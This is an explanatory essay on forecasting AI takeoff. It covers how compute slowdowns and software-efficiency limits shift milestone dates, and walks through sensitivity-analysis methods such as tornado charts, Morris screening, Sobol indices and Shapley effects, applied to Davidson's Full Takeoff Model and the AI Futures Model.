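Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. They assumed that time horizon rises as a power of effective compute and that software progress depends on experiment compute. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth eventually halves the rates of both software progress and time-horizon growth. When human researchers are included in the calculation, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead.

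In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years, because higher reliability takes longer to reach and more of the progress has to happen during the slow period.

These delays assume that AI does not speed up research enough to make up for the missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a software-driven explosion, so their calculation applies only until one begins. They also start from METR's slower long-run trend. If horizons instead doubled every 4 months, Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour horizon would grow to a work-month by spring 2028, before a slowdown could have much effect.

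The same rule shows how Kwa's compute assumption would change the steady trend. Suppose horizons double every 4 months while compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If compute growth dropped to twofold, the doubling time would rise to 5.5 months, and at 1.25-fold it would be 17 months. If the first drop, to twofold, came at the start of 2030, the one-work-year threshold would still be reached in mid-2029, but the 125-work-year threshold would move from October 2031 to about June 2032.

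The slowdown doesn't change the dates of milestones expected before it, but it delays later milestones, with the latest delayed most. Its effect on takeoff duration depends on when the automated coder arrives and whether software progress can sustain itself. If it can't, slow growth in chips could add years to the takeoff.

### Limits on software and intelligence

Software efficiency can't improve forever, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. Forethought's explosion model used a range of 6 to 16 further orders of magnitude, which is a ten-billion-fold difference in the final level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a central figure of about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more.

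The same essay estimates that better chips could add about 2 orders of magnitude with current technology, and about 6 in total if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of computation. No comparable law gives the maximum efficiency of AI software, so the figure for software depends more on judgement.

This limit matters more for larger gains, as an invented example shows. Suppose software improves by one order of magnitude a year at first, and the rate then falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude remaining. The first tenfold gain takes between 1.03 and 1.09 years for any limit from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. A gain of 4 orders of magnitude takes 4.6 years if the limit is 16, 4.9 if it is 12 and 6.6 if it is 6. A gain of 6 takes 7.5 years if the limit is 16 and 8.3 if it is 12, but if the limit is 6, software keeps getting closer to that gain without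 ever reaching it.

A forecast depends more on the upper limit on software improvement when its milestone uses up more of the improvement available. Kwa's model has no such limit, and most of its runs gain 3 to 7 orders of magnitude by 2035. A run near the top of that range would exceed Forethought's lowest limit if both are counted from the same starting point.

The AI Futures Model ends with AI approaching the limits of intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, these limits slow progress somewhat but usually do not greatly affect the time to superintelligence, and they affect the time to the automated coder even less. They matter mainly for how far AI goes beyond superintelligence, unless the true limit is much lower than modellers expect.

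### Why early data don't show the ceiling

An S-shaped curve looks almost exponential at first, whatever its ceiling. Far below the midpoint, the logistic formula is close to K × e^x, where K is the ceiling, so raising the ceiling by 5% has the same effect as moving the curve about 0.05 units to the left. Forecasters can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but they can't tell a higher ceiling from an earlier start.

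Suppose AI does 10% of research tasks in year 0 and 40% in year 1. The table shows four logistic curves with different ceilings, each fitted exactly to those two measurements, assuming that capability grows at a steady rate.

| Ceiling | Year 0.5 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105% | 21.3% | 82% | 100% | year 3.0 |
| 101% | 21.4% | 80% | 97% | year 3.8 |
| 100% | 21.4% | 80% | 96% | never |
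| 80% | 21.9% | 70% | 78% | never |

A third measurement in the middle of year 0 would hardly help distinguish the four curves, which differ by only 0.6 percentage points then. Kwa's range for the share of tasks automated in January 2026 is 25% to 50%, about forty times as wide as that difference. By year 2, a good measurement could rule out the 80% ceiling, but the other three curves would still be within two points of each other. In year 3, the speed-up 1/(1 − *f*) would be about 5 with the 80% ceiling, 25 with the 100% ceiling and 32 with the 101% ceiling. With the 105% ceiling, human labour would no longer limit the speed-up.

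Whitfill and colleagues faced a similar problem with real data. They compared training compute with time horizon in two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with nearly the same methods at several sizes. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks. After they adjusted for inefficient training, a straight line on logarithmic scales explained 94.9% of the variation within the groups they compared, across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

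They also tried a curve that bends slightly downwards, which explained 97.2%. This kind of curve eventually levels off at a finite time horizon, while the straight line rises without limit. OpenAI's projected compute slowdown delayed a one-week time horizon by 2 years with the straight line and by 7 years with the bent curve. The better fit is only weak evidence for the bend, because it comes from 30 data points and two model families, and the curve has an extra adjustable parameter.

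## How the influence of a parameter is measured

Modellers measure a parameter's influence on the takeoff date by changing the inputs, rerunning the model and comparing the results, which is called sensitivity analysis. They do this because they seldom have a formula for how the date depends on each of several dozen parameters. Some methods need a few dozen runs and others need hundreds of thousands. The methods also measure different things, so two of them can rank the same parameters differently.

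In the steady-growth formula, the time to a milestone is T × n, where T is the doubling time and n is the number of doublings. Suppose a forecaster expects T to be 5 months, with a standard deviation of 1 month, and n to be 10, with a standard deviation of 4. If errors in T and n are independent, the expected time is 50 months.

### Derivatives and elasticities

The method that takes the least computation is to raise one parameter slightly, rerun the model and divide the change in the result by the change in the parameter, which estimates the derivative. Doing this for every parameter takes one central run plus one run per parameter, or 34 runs for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model.

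In the example, the derivative with respect to T is n = 10, so an extra month of doubling time adds 10 months to the wait. The derivative with respect to n is T = 5, so an extra doubling adds 5 months. Nobody can compare these directly, because a month and a doubling are different units. Elasticities remove the units by using percentages:

elasticity = (derivative) × (parameter / result)

For T this is 10 × 5/50 = 1, and for n it is 5 × 10/50 = 1. A 1% increase in either parameter makes the wait 1% longer, so by this measure they matter equally.

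Neither measure accounts for how uncertain the parameters are. Multiplying each derivative by the parameter's standard deviation gives 10 months for T and 20 months for n, which is a rough guide to their importance.

A derivative describes the model only near the point where the modeller measured it. Doubling the threshold, for example, can add months to the time needed to reach it if growth is exponential, but only days if growth is superexponential. A modeller who measures the effect of the threshold under one kind of growth learns almost nothing about its effect under the other.

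### One parameter at a time

A modeller can take larger steps by setting each parameter in turn to the low and high ends of its range while keeping the others at their central values. For 33 parameters this takes 67 runs. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

Moving T by one standard deviation in each direction gives waits of 40 to 60 months, and doing the same with n gives 30 to 70, so the bar for n in a tornado chart is twice as long. But if the modeller moves each parameter by 20%, both bars run from 40 to 60. A tornado chart is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the range over which each parameter was moved.

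The chart also leaves out the effect of changing parameters together. If T and n are both one standard deviation too low, the wait is 24 months, and if both are one standard deviation too high, it is 84 months, and both results fall outside the range of the longest bar.

In some models, when the returns to research, r, equal 1, every doubling of software efficiency takes equally long, whatever the value of λ, the exponent for duplicated research. A tornado chart centred on r = 1 would therefore give λ a bar of zero length, even though a higher λ shortens the time for ten doublings when r is above 1 and lengthens it when r is below 1.

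*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) argues that one-at-a-time analysis is adequate only for linear models, in which a parameter has the same effect everywhere. It illustrates the problem with a geometric argument from an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Three parameters, each with a range of length 1, form a cube of possible combinations. Moving one parameter at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten parameters the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube.

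By the same formula, the share is 1.6% for Kwa's model, which has 8 parameters, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the AI Futures Model, which has 33. The tested points cover even less than the sphere, since they all lie on a few lines through its centre. A ranking based on one-at-a-time runs may still be right if the model behaves much the same everywhere, but those runs can't show whether it does.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and 41% used global methods, which vary the parameters together. The other 25% were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. The total for inadequate work is less certain, since it is 42% in the abstract and "up to 65%" in the conclusions. Only 7% of the papers used clearly linear models.

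Some papers had only an uncertainty analysis, which shows how widely the results spread but not which parameters cause the spread. A takeoff forecast that reports only a median and an 80% interval from a Monte Carlo simulation has the same limitation. In medicine and economics, the reviewers often found papers that ran a proper Monte Carlo simulation but ranked the parameters with a one-at-a-time tornado chart. Simple scatterplots of the simulated results against each parameter would have given a better ranking.

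One-at-a-time runs are still useful for answering a specific question, such as how far a date would move if the doubling time were 4.5 months instead of 4. They also make the cause of a change obvious, which Saltelli and colleagues think is one reason the method remains popular. But using them to rank the parameters of a nonlinear model is a mistake.

### Morris screening

Max Morris published a cheap improvement in 1991. The modeller starts from a random combination of parameters, moves one parameter by a fixed step, then moves another from there, and continues until each has moved once. Each move gives an elementary effect:

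EE = (result after the step − result before it) / size of the step

The modeller then repeats this from other random starting points. Ten starting points for a model with 33 parameters take 10 × 34 = 340 runs.

The average size of a parameter's elementary effects measures its overall influence. Their standard deviation measures how much the effect varies across the parameter space. A large standard deviation means that the parameter interacts with others or that the forecast responds to it nonlinearly, but doesn't show which.

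In the example, let T range from 3 to 7 months and n from 2 to 18, with starting points spread evenly over both ranges. The average effect, measured per full range, is 40 months for T and 80 months for n. Both effects have a standard deviation of about 18 months, because each parameter's effect depends on the value of the other.

The modeller has to ignore plus and minus signs when averaging a parameter's effects, because opposite effects partly cancel in an ordinary average and the parameter could appear to have little influence. For example, if the first doubling takes a year, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 shortens the time for ten doublings by 1.9 years when r is 2 but lengthens it by 9.4 years when r is 0.8.

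Morris screening can identify parameters that hardly matter, but it doesn't measure what share of the uncertainty comes from each of the others. If its starting points are evenly spread, it also gives unlikely extreme values as much weight as likely ones. Its main use is to shorten the list of parameters before an analysis that takes more computation.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based methods measure a parameter's importance directly, by finding how much of the forecast's variance (the square of its standard deviation) comes from that parameter. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes these methods as a reference among practitioners and names the first-order index and the total index as the most widely used measures. Ilya Sobol' introduced the first-order index in 1993, and Homma and Saltelli added the total index in 1996.

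The first-order index of a parameter x, for a result y, is

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

E(y | x) is the average result when x is fixed and the other parameters vary. V(E(y | x)) is the variance of that average as x changes. If x is independent of the other parameters, S is the share of the variance of y that a forecaster could expect to remove by learning x exactly.

In the example, the average wait for a given n is 5n months, which has a variance of 5² × 4² = 400. The average wait for a given T is 10T, which has a variance of 10² × 1² = 100. The full variance of T × n also includes the product of the variances of T and n, 1² × 4² = 16, because an error in T matters more when n is large.

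| Source | Variance (months²) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| n alone | 400 | 78% |
| T alone | 100 | 19% |
| Interaction of T and n | 16 | 3% |
| Total | 516 | 100% |

The parameters have equal elasticities, but n contributes four times as much to the variance because the forecaster knows it less well. The standard deviation of the wait is √516, or 22.7 months. Learning n exactly would reduce the variance to 116 on average, a standard deviation of about 11 months. Learning T exactly would reduce the variance to 416 on average, a standard deviation of about 20 months.

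The total index adds the interactions that involve the parameter:

S_total = E(V(y | all parameters except x)) / V(y)

To calculate the total index of a parameter x, the modeller fixes every other parameter, calculates the variance that remains, and averages it over the values of the other parameters. The average is 416 for n, or 81% of the total variance, and 116 for T, or 22%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the interaction between n and T counts towards both. A modeller can safely fix a parameter if its total index is close to zero. A first-order index close to zero is not enough, since the parameter may affect the output only in combination with others, as λ can.

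Few real models allow such a calculation by hand. The pick-freeze method is one way to estimate first-order indices. The modeller runs the model twice with the same value of x but new random draws of every other parameter, and repeats this for many values of x. The correlation between the paired results estimates the index. For T × n, pairs that share n would have a correlation of 0.78.

*Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) gives the number of runs this approach needs as 2N for one index and (p + 1)N for the first-order indices of all p parameters, where N is the sample size. With N = 10,000, computing all the first-order indices for the AI Futures Model would take 340,000 runs, or nearly four days on one processor at one second per run. If Morris screening first reduced the list to ten parameters, 110,000 runs would be enough.

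A modeller who already has a large Monte Carlo sample can get rough first-order indices without new runs. They sort the runs by one parameter, divide them into groups and average the result in each group. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, approximates that parameter's index. If the model is slow, the modeller can fit a simpler approximation to a few hundred runs and analyse that instead. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists such approximations as one of the three main families of global methods, along with screening and variance-based methods.

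Variance weights extreme results heavily, so a few very late arrivals can dominate the ranking. The size of the interactions also depends on the scale. The logarithm of T × n is log T + log n, so the 3% interaction disappears if the forecaster analyses the logarithm of the wait.

### Correlated parameters

The standard interpretation of Sobol indices assumes the parameters are independent, which is often doubtful in takeoff models. For example, a forecaster who thinks METR's tasks are much easier for AIs than real work may expect both a longer doubling time and a higher threshold. Errors in T and n would then tend to go in the same direction.

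If the parameters are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the wait rises from 516 to 720, so a simulation that draws them independently gives too narrow a forecast. The correlation also makes the indices hard to interpret.

| Measure | T, independent | n, independent | T, correlated | n, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 19% | 78% | 57% | 88% |
| Total index | 22% | 81% | 12% | 43% |
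| Shapley effect | 21% | 79% | 34% | 66% |

When n and T are correlated, the first-order indices add up to 145%, because learning n also gives information about T, and the variance that n and T share is counted twice. The total indices add up to only 55%, because each excludes that shared variance.

Shapley effects solve this by dividing the shared part between the parameters, as Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, explain. They use a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Imagine that a forecaster learns the true values of the parameters one after another. The Shapley effect of a parameter is the share of the variance that it explains when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

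Shapley effect of x = average of [V(E(y | earlier parameters and x)) − V(E(y | earlier parameters))] / V(y)

In the correlated example, T explains 57% of the variance if the forecaster learns it first and 12% if the forecaster already knows n. T's Shapley effect is the average of the two, 34%. The Shapley effects of all the parameters always add up to 100%.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sets of parameters doubles with each parameter added. There are 256 sets for 8 parameters and 8.6 billion for 33, so modellers have to sample from the possible orders of the parameters. They also have to estimate the correlations between parameters, and takeoff forecasters have even less evidence for these than for the ranges.

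A Shapley effect measures how informative a quantity is about the result, not whether it causes the result. A quantity that doesn't appear in the model's equations can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that does. Measuring that quantity would improve the forecast, but changing it in the model would not change the result.

### Simulations that never reach the milestone

The mean and variance of an arrival date are defined only if every simulation run produces one, and takeoff models often have runs that don't. The AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) that in some runs the acceleration fizzles out and AI can't reach superintelligence without more compute.

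If modellers assign a late date to runs that never reach the forecast event, the ranking of parameters depends on that date, which has nothing to do with AI. In an invented example, 90% of runs reach the event after about 5 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and 10% never reach it. The difference between reaching and not reaching the event accounts for 98% of the variance if the modeller records the missing runs as 50 years, 85% if the modeller records them as 20 years, and none if the modeller drops them.

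Even when every run reaches takeoff, the average date can be meaningless. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models research as a series of separate improvements that come at random times, and more often as AI gets better. In this model, capability always becomes infinite at some finite date if r is above 1, with chance affecting only the date, and never does if r is 1 or less.

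In the smooth version of the model, the time until capability becomes infinite is inversely proportional to λ − β, where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If initial growth is equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, this time is about 17 months when λ − β is 0.39, the value Li and colleagues use for illustration. It is 14 years at 0.039 and 139 years at 0.0039. If a forecaster gives real weight to values all the way down to zero, very long waits are common enough to make the mean wait infinite, even among runs in which capability does become infinite. A computer would still print an average, but it would not converge as the modeller added more runs.

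A milestone a fixed number of doublings away avoids this problem, because the wait stays finite near r = 1. But the wait can still be thousands of years at the bottom of Forethought's range for r, and those runs would account for most of the variance.

Two other measures work better. The first is the change in the median arrival date when a parameter moves from the low to the high end of its range while the others vary at random. Kwa's sensitivity charts for METR use this measure, which can be calculated as long as arrival occurs in more than half of the runs. The second is the change in the probability of arrival by a stated date, which can be calculated regardless of how many runs end without arrival.

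The next table shows both measures for the T × n example, assuming that T and n are independent and follow log-normal distributions, which exclude negative values. Each parameter moves from its 10th to its 90th percentile.

| Parameter | Values | Median wait | Chance of arrival within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3.8 to 6.3 months | 35 to 59 months | 52% to 10% |
| n | 5.7 to 15.2 | 28 to 75 months | 90% to below 0.1% |

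Sobol indices also work for a yes-or-no result. The modeller sets y to 1 if a run reaches the milestone by the date and to 0 if it doesn't. If a fraction p of runs reach it, the variance of y is p(1 − p). Tadepalli did this for whether an intelligence explosion occurs at all, and estimated the indices with a pick-freeze design. For correlated parameters, *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) applies Shapley effects to whether a result crosses a threshold.

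The ranking of parameters depends on the date being forecast. The growth rate of compute after 2030 can't change the chance of an automated coder by 2029, but it may greatly change the chance by 2040. Saltelli and colleagues recommend analysing the question the model is supposed to answer, because a parameter can matter for one output and not another.

### Jumps in the outcome

The answer to whether software progress keeps accelerating changes abruptly at r = 1. The derivative of this yes-or-no result is zero at r = 0.8 and at r = 1.2, so a local method would show no influence of r at either point. A tornado chart that varies r from 1.1 to 1.5 would also show no influence, but one that varies it from 0.9 to 1.5 would give r the largest possible bar. Morris screening detects the jump only if some of its steps cross r = 1.

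Variance-based methods can handle a jump, but a jump tends to create large interactions, because whether one parameter matters depends on how close the others have brought the result to the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the variance, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and those inputs.

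A simpler method is Monte Carlo filtering. The modeller separates the runs that reached the milestone from those that didn't and compares the values of each parameter in the two groups. If r is usually above 1 in the first group and below 1 in the second, while the starting horizon looks the same in both, then only r distinguishes the two groups. The modeller can also analyse the dates in the usual way for the runs that reached the milestone, provided they state clearly that the results apply only to those runs.

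### Whose ranges?

All the measures of importance depend on the modeller's ranges. Suppose that a second forecaster agrees that T is about 5 months and n is about 10, but gives both a standard deviation of 2. T now contributes 10² × 2² = 400 to the variance, n contributes 5² × 2² = 100, and the interaction again contributes 16. The second forecast has the same mean and standard deviation as the first, but T now accounts for 78% of the variance and n for 19%, so the two forecasters would disagree about which parameter to investigate first.

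Many of the parameter ranges in takeoff models come from one person or a small group. The AI Futures Project bases only some of its parameter values on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Forethought's range for how much further AI software can improve involves "a fair amount of guesswork". A ranking of parameters based on such ranges shows which of the modeller's uncertainties affect the forecast most. It may be a poor guide to where the forecast is wrong, since people can be overconfident about the parameters they have misjudged.

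Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to be frank about how they arrived at their ranges. They also note that modellers may be tempted to make the ranges too narrow, because honest ranges can produce a forecast too wide to be useful to the people who commissioned it.

### Choosing between equations

A modeller who gives each possible equation a probability, as Lifland did for time-horizon growth, can rank the choice of equation alongside the parameters. A switch variable selects the equation for each run, and the modeller calculates a sensitivity index for that variable.

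For example, suppose that a milestone is 16 doublings away and the first doubling is expected to take 6 months, with a standard deviation of 1 month. The forecaster gives equal probability to steady growth and to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The total wait is 16 times as long as the first doubling if growth is steady and about 8.1 times as long if it accelerates. Uncertainty about the type of growth then accounts for 77% of the variance in the wait, uncertainty about the length of the first doubling for 20%, and their interaction for 2%. If the forecaster gives accelerating growth only a 10% chance, the share due to the type of growth drops to 46%.

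Some parameters appear in only one of the equations. For example, the amount by which each doubling shortens has no effect in runs with steady growth, so part of its influence appears as an interaction with the switch. The modeller can include this interaction by using total indices, or by grouping the switch with its parameters and calculating one index for the group.

A switch can only select between equations that someone has written into the model. If all of those equations leave out the supply of training data, for instance, the analysis attributes none of the variance to it, however much it may affect the real date.

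## What published analyses of takeoff models found

Most published tests of takeoff models change one parameter at a time. Tadepalli's variance-based analysis is an exception, but it covers only whether an intelligence explosion occurs and gives no dates.

### The Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) built its forecast around two quantities. The training requirement is the compute needed to train, with 2020 algorithms, an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train that AI than one that can do 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guesses were 10³⁶ FLOP for the training requirement and four orders of magnitude for the gap, though he found anything from one to eight plausible.

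To find out which parameters mattered, he and Epoch AI moved each one from a "conservative" value, which slows takeoff, to an "aggressive" value, which speeds it up, and kept the others fixed. He ranked seven parameters by their effect on takeoff duration:

1. The training requirement.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which determines how much faster research goes when effort doubles.
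4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate software and hardware research than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far a company can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer.

Epoch AI describes the report with these results as a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

A simple calculation that leaves out AI's help with research shows why the gap ranks so high. Companies can cross about one order of magnitude quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. After that, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude therefore takes about 8 years, while crossing a gap of two orders takes two or three years.

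The training requirement affects takeoff by limiting the gap, which can't be larger than the distance between today's largest training run and the one needed for full automation. It also affects how many chips are still available when takeoff begins. If powerful AI is easy to train, the largest run uses only a small share of the world's chips at that point, and companies can cross much of the gap by raising that share.

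The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Comparing AI models of different sizes gave Davidson about five orders of magnitude, and comparing brain sizes and abilities in humans and animals gave about two. If the hardest tasks need training on much longer problems, the gap would be more than five. He settled on four. A reviewer of his draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought the gap was probably the most important input and objected to averaging these figures. Several of them were lower bounds, so the reviewer would have given the most weight to the largest, which would make the gap wider and takeoff slower.

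Davidson asked his reviewers how to change the sensitivity analysis. One reviewer warned that a parameter's effect may differ when the others are not at their default values, and asked for each parameter's average effect over many values of the others, the interaction between each pair of parameters, and the correlation between each parameter and the results across all simulations.

Changing the parameters together can have a large effect on how long takeoff lasts. In the medium scenario of Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff lasts 5 years with his best guesses, under 5 months with aggressive values and 27 years with conservative ones.

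### Ten thousand simulations

Davidson and Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples. For most parameters, half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Some parameters were correlated, so investment in different areas of AI tended to grow quickly or slowly together, and a high training requirement tended to come with a wide gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes, but no parameter could take a value outside its range.

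The simulation redrew any combination of parameter values that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortened the median takeoff to about 4 years, compared with 5 years when every parameter was at its best guess. Including the possibility that AI can automate research more easily than the rest of the economy lowered the median further, to 2.9 years. The one-at-a-time ranking therefore measures sensitivity around a takeoff that is slower than most of the simulated ones.

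Davidson then repeated the simulation with a median training requirement 100,000 times lower.

| Result | Percentile | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of full automation | 10th | 2029 | 2027 |
| | 50th | 2043 | 2033 |
| | 90th | 2100 or later | 2054 |
| Takeoff duration | 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| | 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| | 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

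The lower requirement makes the median date ten years earlier and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. But the takeoff durations include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. With the higher requirement, at least a tenth of the runs don't, so the table leaves out many of the runs with the slowest progress.

A separate test removed AI's contribution to research and economic growth. Davidson summarises the result by saying that AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, but the effect varies considerably across the scenarios in his *Takeoff speeds report*. In the short-timeline scenario, AI's help cuts takeoff from 16.5 years to 3.7, a factor of 4.5. In the medium scenario with conservative parameters, it cuts takeoff from 46.5 years to 27, a factor of only 1.7. How much this feedback matters therefore depends on the other parameters, as the reviewer suspected might be true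 of parameters in general.

### When harder automation brings milestones forward

The two most influential parameters of the Full Takeoff Model sometimes move dates in unexpected directions. If the training requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation forward, because AI needs less compute to do the first 20% of tasks and so starts to help with research earlier. So a value that is "aggressive" for takeoff duration can be "conservative" for the date of full automation. The reviewer of the draft found this so counterintuitive that *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommends pointing it out wherever it might come up, including in the sensitivity analysis on the model's website.

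This first effect has a plausible real-world cause. A critic of the model found a second effect that comes from how the code fills in the rest of the automation curve. If a forecaster decides that full automation is harder than expected, but leaves the compute needed for 20% of tasks unchanged, the model predicts that AI will do the easiest tasks *sooner*.

The critic traced this to a few lines of code. The program takes the seventh root of the gap, called the unit u, and calculates the compute needed for each share of tasks by dividing the training requirement by a power of u:

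compute needed = training requirement / u^k

The exponent k is 0 for 100% of tasks, 4 for 50%, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10% and 9.5 for 5%. For 20% of tasks, the divisor uᵏ equals the gap, so if the requirement and the gap both rise a thousandfold, the compute needed stays the same. For easier tasks, k is above 7, so the divisor rises more than a thousandfold and the compute needed falls.

The table shows the effect of raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The last column uses the critic's replacement code, in which the figures below 20% depend only on the 20% figure.

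| Share of tasks | Best guess | Harder full automation, original code | Harder full automation, critic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |

In the original code, making full automation harder cuts the compute AI needs to do 5% of tasks to about a twelfth. This has large consequences because Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI once it can do 6% of tasks, after which investment grows much faster. The wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier as a result. It can come earlier even if the forecaster also makes the 20% level somewhat harder to reach.

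With the critic's code, the date of the investment boom did not change, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. The critic also tested the opposite change, in which one clever trick takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. In the original code, this delayed the boom by 3 years and brought full automation forward by just over a year. In the critic's code, it brought full automation forward by 3.4 years and did not affect the date of the boom.

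The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that the step from 1% to 20% of tasks takes half as many orders of magnitude as the step from 20% to 100%. Davidson thought the first step was probably at least as large as the second, but he made it smaller because a larger first step would have implied, in scenarios with a wide gap, that the AI of the time could already do far more than 1% of tasks. He expected other curves to change the results "somewhat", with most of the effect coming from the gap. When the critic adjusted the replacement code to match Davidson's view of the first step, the timeline shortened by a little over two years.

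The importance report has no entry for the exponents, because they are part of the code and not parameters. The critic's alternative isn't clearly better because, as Davidson pointed out to the critic, tasks bunched closely together above 20% might well be bunched below it too. But the example shows that a forecaster can change a parameter for one reason and get a result that comes from an unrelated assumption.

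The critic also objected to Davidson's claim that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. This is true in the model if only the gap changes, but whatever slows takeoff in reality may change other parameters too. For example, if companies struggle to integrate AI into their work, the gap may be wider, the tasks left to people may hold back research more, and longer thinking may be too expensive to make up for smaller training runs. When the critic changed all of these together, takeoff slowed and full automation came later.

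The reviewer of the draft also questioned the model's multiplication of compute by software efficiency, which implies that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In one comparison of two designs for speech models, the newer design's advantage grew with the compute used. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* estimates that ignoring this growth would understate the benefit of one such advance by a factor of about 150 between training runs of 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. Three such advances would together give a factor of several million, which is larger than the whole best-guess gap.

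### The AI Futures Model

When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* models in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding became about 3 to 5 years later. Much of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before then. A sensitivity analysis of either version alone would not have shown this difference.

The modellers published what they call a basic sensitivity analysis of the new model. The five main sliders on its website control the parameters with the largest effects on timelines and takeoff. Visitors can also test a few of the model's structural choices by switching off some of its features.

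After talking to the modellers, Kwa wrote that the time to the automated coder depends mostly on the doubling-difficulty factor, which he had found could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The present doubling time and the time-horizon threshold also matter a lot. All three are used only to determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and one of the modellers said they could have estimated this amount differently, for example from biological anchors. In his note for METR, Kwa suggested that estimates of uplift would give much narrower ranges than time horizons do.

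The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The model measures taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. It assumes that a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median, about one in a thousand, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If AI gains s standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, its taste doubles m times, where

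m = s × log₂(3.7) / 3.1 ≈ 0.61s

As in the earlier account of the taste-only singularity, progress accelerates without more compute if m is greater than β, the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If β were 1, AI would have to gain more than 1.6 standard deviations per doubling. If the best human researchers had only twice the median taste, it would have to gain more than 3.1. The assumed spread of human talent therefore has a strong effect on a forecast about AI, and Kwa lists it among six other parameters that could stretch this stage to more than six and a half years. The other five are:

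- The growth rate of software efficiency in 2024.
- How much research slows down with a tenth of the compute for experiments.
- How fast research would go with unlimited coding labour.
- The research taste of the first automated coder.
- How much a superhuman AI researcher has to improve to match the top experts in virtually every field.

Kwa attributes the influence of unlimited coding labour mostly to how uncertain the modellers are about its effect.

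He also questioned whether taste keeps growing exponentially far beyond the human range. If it does, a researcher 9 standard deviations above the median would have ideas roughly 50 times as good. A modeller replied that the full model has upper limits on taste, and that exponential growth seems to hold within the human range. In a survey of 12 people, the gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the profession as over the whole upper half. The modeller advised taking such a small survey with "a huge grain of salt". The survey also can't show what happens beyond the best humans.

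The median simulation with Lifland's settings takes 5 years to go from automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median forecast is 2 years and Kokotajlo's is 1.5, because both expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Their adjustments for what the model leaves out matter about as much as some of its most influential parameters.

### How a parameter for the first stage changed the second

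Kwa noticed that the doubling-difficulty factor, which is supposed to affect only the date of the automated coder, also changed the takeoff duration. In the model, going from automated coder to superintelligence took 2.7 years with a factor of 0.90 and more than 4 years with a factor of 1.00.

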